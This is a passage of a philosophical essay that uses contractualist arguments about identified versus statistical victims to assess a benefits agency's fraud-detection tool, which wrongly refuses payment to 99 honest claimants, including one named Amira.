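Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler objected to this preference in a debate about AIDS in Africa, where some argued that a limited budget would save more people if spent on prevention. They wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". A benefits agency faces a similar choice if its staff have time either to help five people who have complained or to correct a fault that would cause 50 wrongful refusals. Helping the five would leave 45 more people without their money than correcting the fault would.

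In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) considers a case in which either choice saves the same number of people. Alice and one of four other women will die unless you act. You can save either Alice or the other woman, but you don't know which of the four she is. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer Alice, because one woman lives and one dies in either case. Żuradzki examines several arguments for preferring Alice and finds none convincing.

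The same preference can make people more willing to harm those they can't identify. Żuradzki cites the philosopher John Broome, who noted that people object much more strongly to a large construction project if it endangers a known person than if it will almost certainly kill someone who can't be named in advance. Similarly, an agency that introduces a fraud tool with a 1% false positive rate can be practically certain that the tool will flag honest people, but none of them can object yet.

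Some statistical victims cannot be identified, even in principle. After a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no fact about which people would have died without it. But each of the 98 claimants has a name and a file, and the agency knows less about them than about Amira only because it has not checked the refused claims to find them.

### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

Utilitarians add up gains and losses across people, while contractualists compare the objections of single individuals. Under contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. For contractualists, saving one person's life comes before preventing any number of headaches, because no single person suffers all the headaches.

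Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. "Ex ante" contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, so they count a small chance of a serious harm as a small burden. "Ex post" contractualists count in full the burdens of the people whom the policy will foreseeably harm, even if nobody yet knows who they are.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the first version. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would reasonably choose the second vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so Frick chooses the second vaccine for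 all of them, although about 1,000 will die. Afterwards, he can tell each family that he did what was best for their child given what he knew.

To apply the two versions to the benefits tool, suppose a wrongful refusal costs an honest claimant £500. The agency could prevent all wrongful refusals and catch just as much fraud by asking every claimant for extra documents, but this would cost each claimant £10 in time and travel.

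| Effect on the 9,900 honest claimants | Fraud tool | Documents from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected loss beforehand | 1% of £500 = £5 | £10 |
| Largest loss to any one person afterwards | £500 | £10 |
| Total loss | 99 × £500 = £49,500 | 9,900 × £10 = £99,000 |

The tool gives everyone better prospects, but it is worse when judged by people's complaints afterwards, because 99 people each lose £500 to spare others a £10 inconvenience. The total loss is also lower with the tool. When everyone faces the same risk, the option with the best prospects always has the lowest total, because the total is each person's expected loss multiplied by the number of people. James raises this worry in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but if they judge by outcomes,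 they can hardly justify the risks of most public policies.

However, the risk differs between claimants. In the earlier example, the tool flags 54 of the 376 honest self-employed claimants, or about 14%. Their expected loss is £72 each, far more than the £10 cost of the documents, so they could reject the tool before it had flagged anyone. Asking only the self-employed for documents would reduce their loss to £10 each and the total loss to about £26,000. The other 45 wrongly flagged claimants would still lose £500 each, so they could still complain afterwards.

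### Does it matter that the agency doesn't know who they are?

Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns victims whose fate is already settled. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children with a particular gene. If doctors know which children they are, Frick's view forbids this vaccine when the leg-paralysing one is available. If the doctors have tested every child but lost the results, his view permits it, because each child again appears to have a 99.9% chance that it will work. Rüger sees no reason why losing the results should make the deaths acceptable.

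Another of Rüger's cases sharpens the objection. A villain will shoot either at one hostage in an ordinary glass box, who will die, or at 25 hostages in stronger boxes, who will survive with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each of the 26 hostages has slightly better prospects when the villain shoots at the ordinary box, so following Frick's view means letting the person in that box die.

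Wrongly flagged claimants are like the children with the gene. If a tool always gives the same output for the same data, the submitted claims already determine which honest claimants it will flag, even though nobody knows who they are. Their 1% risk reflects the agency's ignorance. Steuwer proposes in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that only objective risk, and not ignorance, should reduce the weight of a complaint. On that view, the complaints of the 99 would arguably carry full weight even before the tool runs.

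If not knowing whom a tool harms were always a defence, an agency could make its tool easier to justify by avoiding finding out. Frick partly answers this problem. He considers a similar case in which doctors could identify the children, but only with a very expensive test. He argues that giving the vaccine is then permissible because there are "justifiable limits on the resources" that anyone can expect the doctors to spend. The defence therefore depends on the cost of finding out, and it would be weak for an agency that could identify most of its mistakes by asking for a payslip.

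### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

Judging only by prospects also has an odd consequence for compensation. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Each person under the flight path had a one in a million chance of being injured this way. The airline could pay $500,000 to anyone it injured, or pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to those injured. Both plans have the same expected value, so people who cared only about expected value would have no reason to reject the second, a result Endörfer calls callous.

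Defenders of the prospects view can reply that people are risk-averse and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would overcome ordinary risk aversion, and Jeb would still have no money for his injury. Defenders can also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. But a duty to drive Jeb to hospital would not replace his lost income. A duty generous enough to replace it would also satisfy the ex post view, which would no longer require a ban on flying.

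In the benefits example, paying £5 to each of the 9,900 honest claimants would cost £49,500, the same as paying £500 to each of the 99. Only the second would put right what happened to Amira. The complaint against using the tool would be much weaker if the agency fully compensated all 99, including for missed rent and other losses, but it would first have to find the other 98.

Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* develops a hybrid of the two versions. A hybrid makes sense for an agency, which can reasonably choose a tool based on the risk it imposes and still owe a remedy to each person it harms.

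### Should the agency help Amira first?

Frick uses a mining accident to argue for giving priority to identified people. Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1% each, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a stronger claim to help than any one miner whose risk would fall by two percentage points. Contractualists do not add the other miners' smaller claims together.

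Rüger replies that this argument favours Jones because of the strength of his claim, not because his identity is known. The number of other miners also matters, unlike the number of headaches, because a larger workforce makes it more likely that someone will die. Frick accepts that with 1,000 other miners, and about 20 expected deaths, it would be right to let Jones die. To explain why, he has to appeal to a principle outside contractualism, which Rüger considers ad hoc.

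Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, gives a different reason to rescue the trapped miner. Stefánsson argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more, morally, when that chance is low, just as £100 usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Raising one miner's chance from zero to nearly 100% would therefore be worth more than raising 100 miners' already good chances by one percentage point each. This is only one consideration, and Stefánsson is unsure how far it extends beyond survival and similarly serious matters such as paralysis, so it might not apply to a lost benefit payment.

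*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) is the newest defence. In its example, you must either pull the trigger of a revolver pointed at someone, with one bullet in six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, sparing it would endanger a real person for nobody's sake.

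Zameska's view seems to require destroying the box even if it had a one in six chance of containing 100 people, which is hard to accept. Zameska replies that the problem arises because contractualism generally doesn't allow claims to be added up, and accepts that some readers may see this as a reason to reject contractualism.

Even if Zameska is right, the argument gives little reason to give Amira's case extra weight. It justifies favouring identified people only when the alternative victims might not exist, however vivid the identified people are. The agency knows that 98 other honest claimants have lost their payments. With a 1% false positive rate and thousands of honest claims, it can also be practically certain that the tool will flag more honest people next year.

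The agency still has a good practical reason to pay Amira first. Her appeal has established that it owes her money, whereas almost half of the other refused claimants committed fraud. Paying her takes minutes and need not delay the search for others who were wrongly refused. The choice becomes difficult only when helping her would take time that staff could use to prevent several other wrongful refusals.

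### Blackstone's ratio

People sometimes defend special concern for a wrongly accused person by citing William Blackstone's maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person. The English jurist published it in 1769, according to *Is it Better that Ten Guilty Persons Go Free Than that One* (Halvorsen, 2004). But the maxim compares two kinds of mistake and doesn't distinguish between innocent people whose names are known and those whose names are not. An agency could follow it using only the counts of 99 false positives and 10 false negatives.

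If one wrongful refusal were as bad as ten missed frauds, an official should refuse a claim only when the chance of fraud was above ten in eleven, or about 91%. The tool's flags are right less than half the time, so even an official who thought the two mistakes equally bad shouldn't refuse payment because of a flag alone. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* argues that nobody takes the number ten literally. The principle is to prefer acquitting the guilty to convicting the innocent, even if this makes verdicts less accurate overall.

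In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), Epps challenges the principle. The principle became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and Epps finds no compelling reason in that history to keep it today. His challenge is stronger for benefits than for criminal trials, because an agency can repay a claimant it wrongly refused but nobody can give back years in prison. It is weaker when the agency also accuses the claimant of fraud and adds a large penalty, as Michigan's agency did.

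The maxim also assumes that a missed offender does less harm than a wrongful punishment. That is plausible for a £500 fraud whose cost is shared by millions of taxpayers. In child protection, a missed case can leave a particular child in danger, so a rule that favoured missed cases would protect some families by exposing other children to harm. The agency has to compare the harm each mistake does before deciding which to prefer.

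### A decision on one's own case

Amira might also complain that nobody considered her own circumstances before refusing her. Eric Loomis made a similar objection to his risk score. Hinsch notes in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that even a score based on sound statistics will wrongly include some people and miss others, which raises questions of fairness even though nobody acted from prejudice.

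All 189 flagged claimants, including the 90 who committed fraud, could demand that somebody read their files, so Amira's complaint is not a claim to priority over statistical victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes fairness in distributing benefits and burdens from fairness in how people should relate to one another. Amira's complaint is of the second kind, so a lower error rate would not fully answer it.

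Equal error rates across groups can still leave individuals with unequal chances of an accurate prediction. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi interpret a principle of Broome's as requiring that actual individuals have equal chances of getting some good, such as an accurate prediction. The benefits tool could wrongly flag 1% of honest men and 1% of honest women, but 14% of the self-employed people in each group. The equal rates for men and women would not reduce a self-employed woman's higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

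Careful attention to each case can produce worse decisions, which is a problem for the claim to individual consideration. Suppose officials who read every file without the tool would wrongly refuse 150 honest claimants, compared with 99 if they followed its flags. Insisting on individual decisions would deny payments to 51 more honest claimants, who might well prefer an accurate decision to a personal one. An official who reads a file also relies on generalisations, such as the assumption that most payslips are genuine.

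This reply is a strong objection to replacing a tool with unaided judgment, but a weaker one to letting claimants respond to a flag. Amira can explain a gap in her earnings that the tool's data do not account for, and the official can check what she says. In the earlier version of the example, officials who reviewed the flagged files cleared 90 of the 99 honest claimants. A review like that gives people a hearing and reduces the number of mistakes.

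### What each view asks of a display

Philosophers have not settled these disputes. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) treats the question as one on which people can reasonably disagree, and the editorial *Two Dreams* (2012) points out that governments have to make policy even when neither side has a decisive argument. An agency designing a report for its managers also has to decide without one, because each view makes different facts important.

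| View | What a manager would need to see |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every victim | The total harm, including an estimate for victims nobody has identified, and what it would cost to prevent |
| Prospects beforehand | The risk to each honest claimant, with separate figures for groups that face a higher risk |
| Complaints afterwards | The worst harm to any one person, how many people suffered it and how many the agency has repaid |
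| Priority for people in the worst position | Cases in which the agency could still prevent or reverse a serious harm |
| Blackstone's ratio | Wrongful refusals and missed frauds as separate counts, with the consequences of each |
| Individual consideration | Whether an official read the file and considered the claimant's reply |

The moral theories in these rows conflict more than the displays they call for. One report could show a manager the £5 average risk, the £72 risk to the self-employed and the 99 losses of £500, but the manager would still have to decide which matters most. A report that gave only the tool's accuracy would satisfy none of the views, because it would not show who bore the risk or how the mistakes affected them. Amira's story alone would also fail, because it would leave out the other 98 losses.

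Amira's successful appeal matters because it proves that the agency made a mistake and shows whom to repay. Her face, her name and her two children give her claim no extra weight under any of these arguments. If the audit later found another honest claimant with the same loss and nothing memorable in the file, the agency would owe that person just as much.
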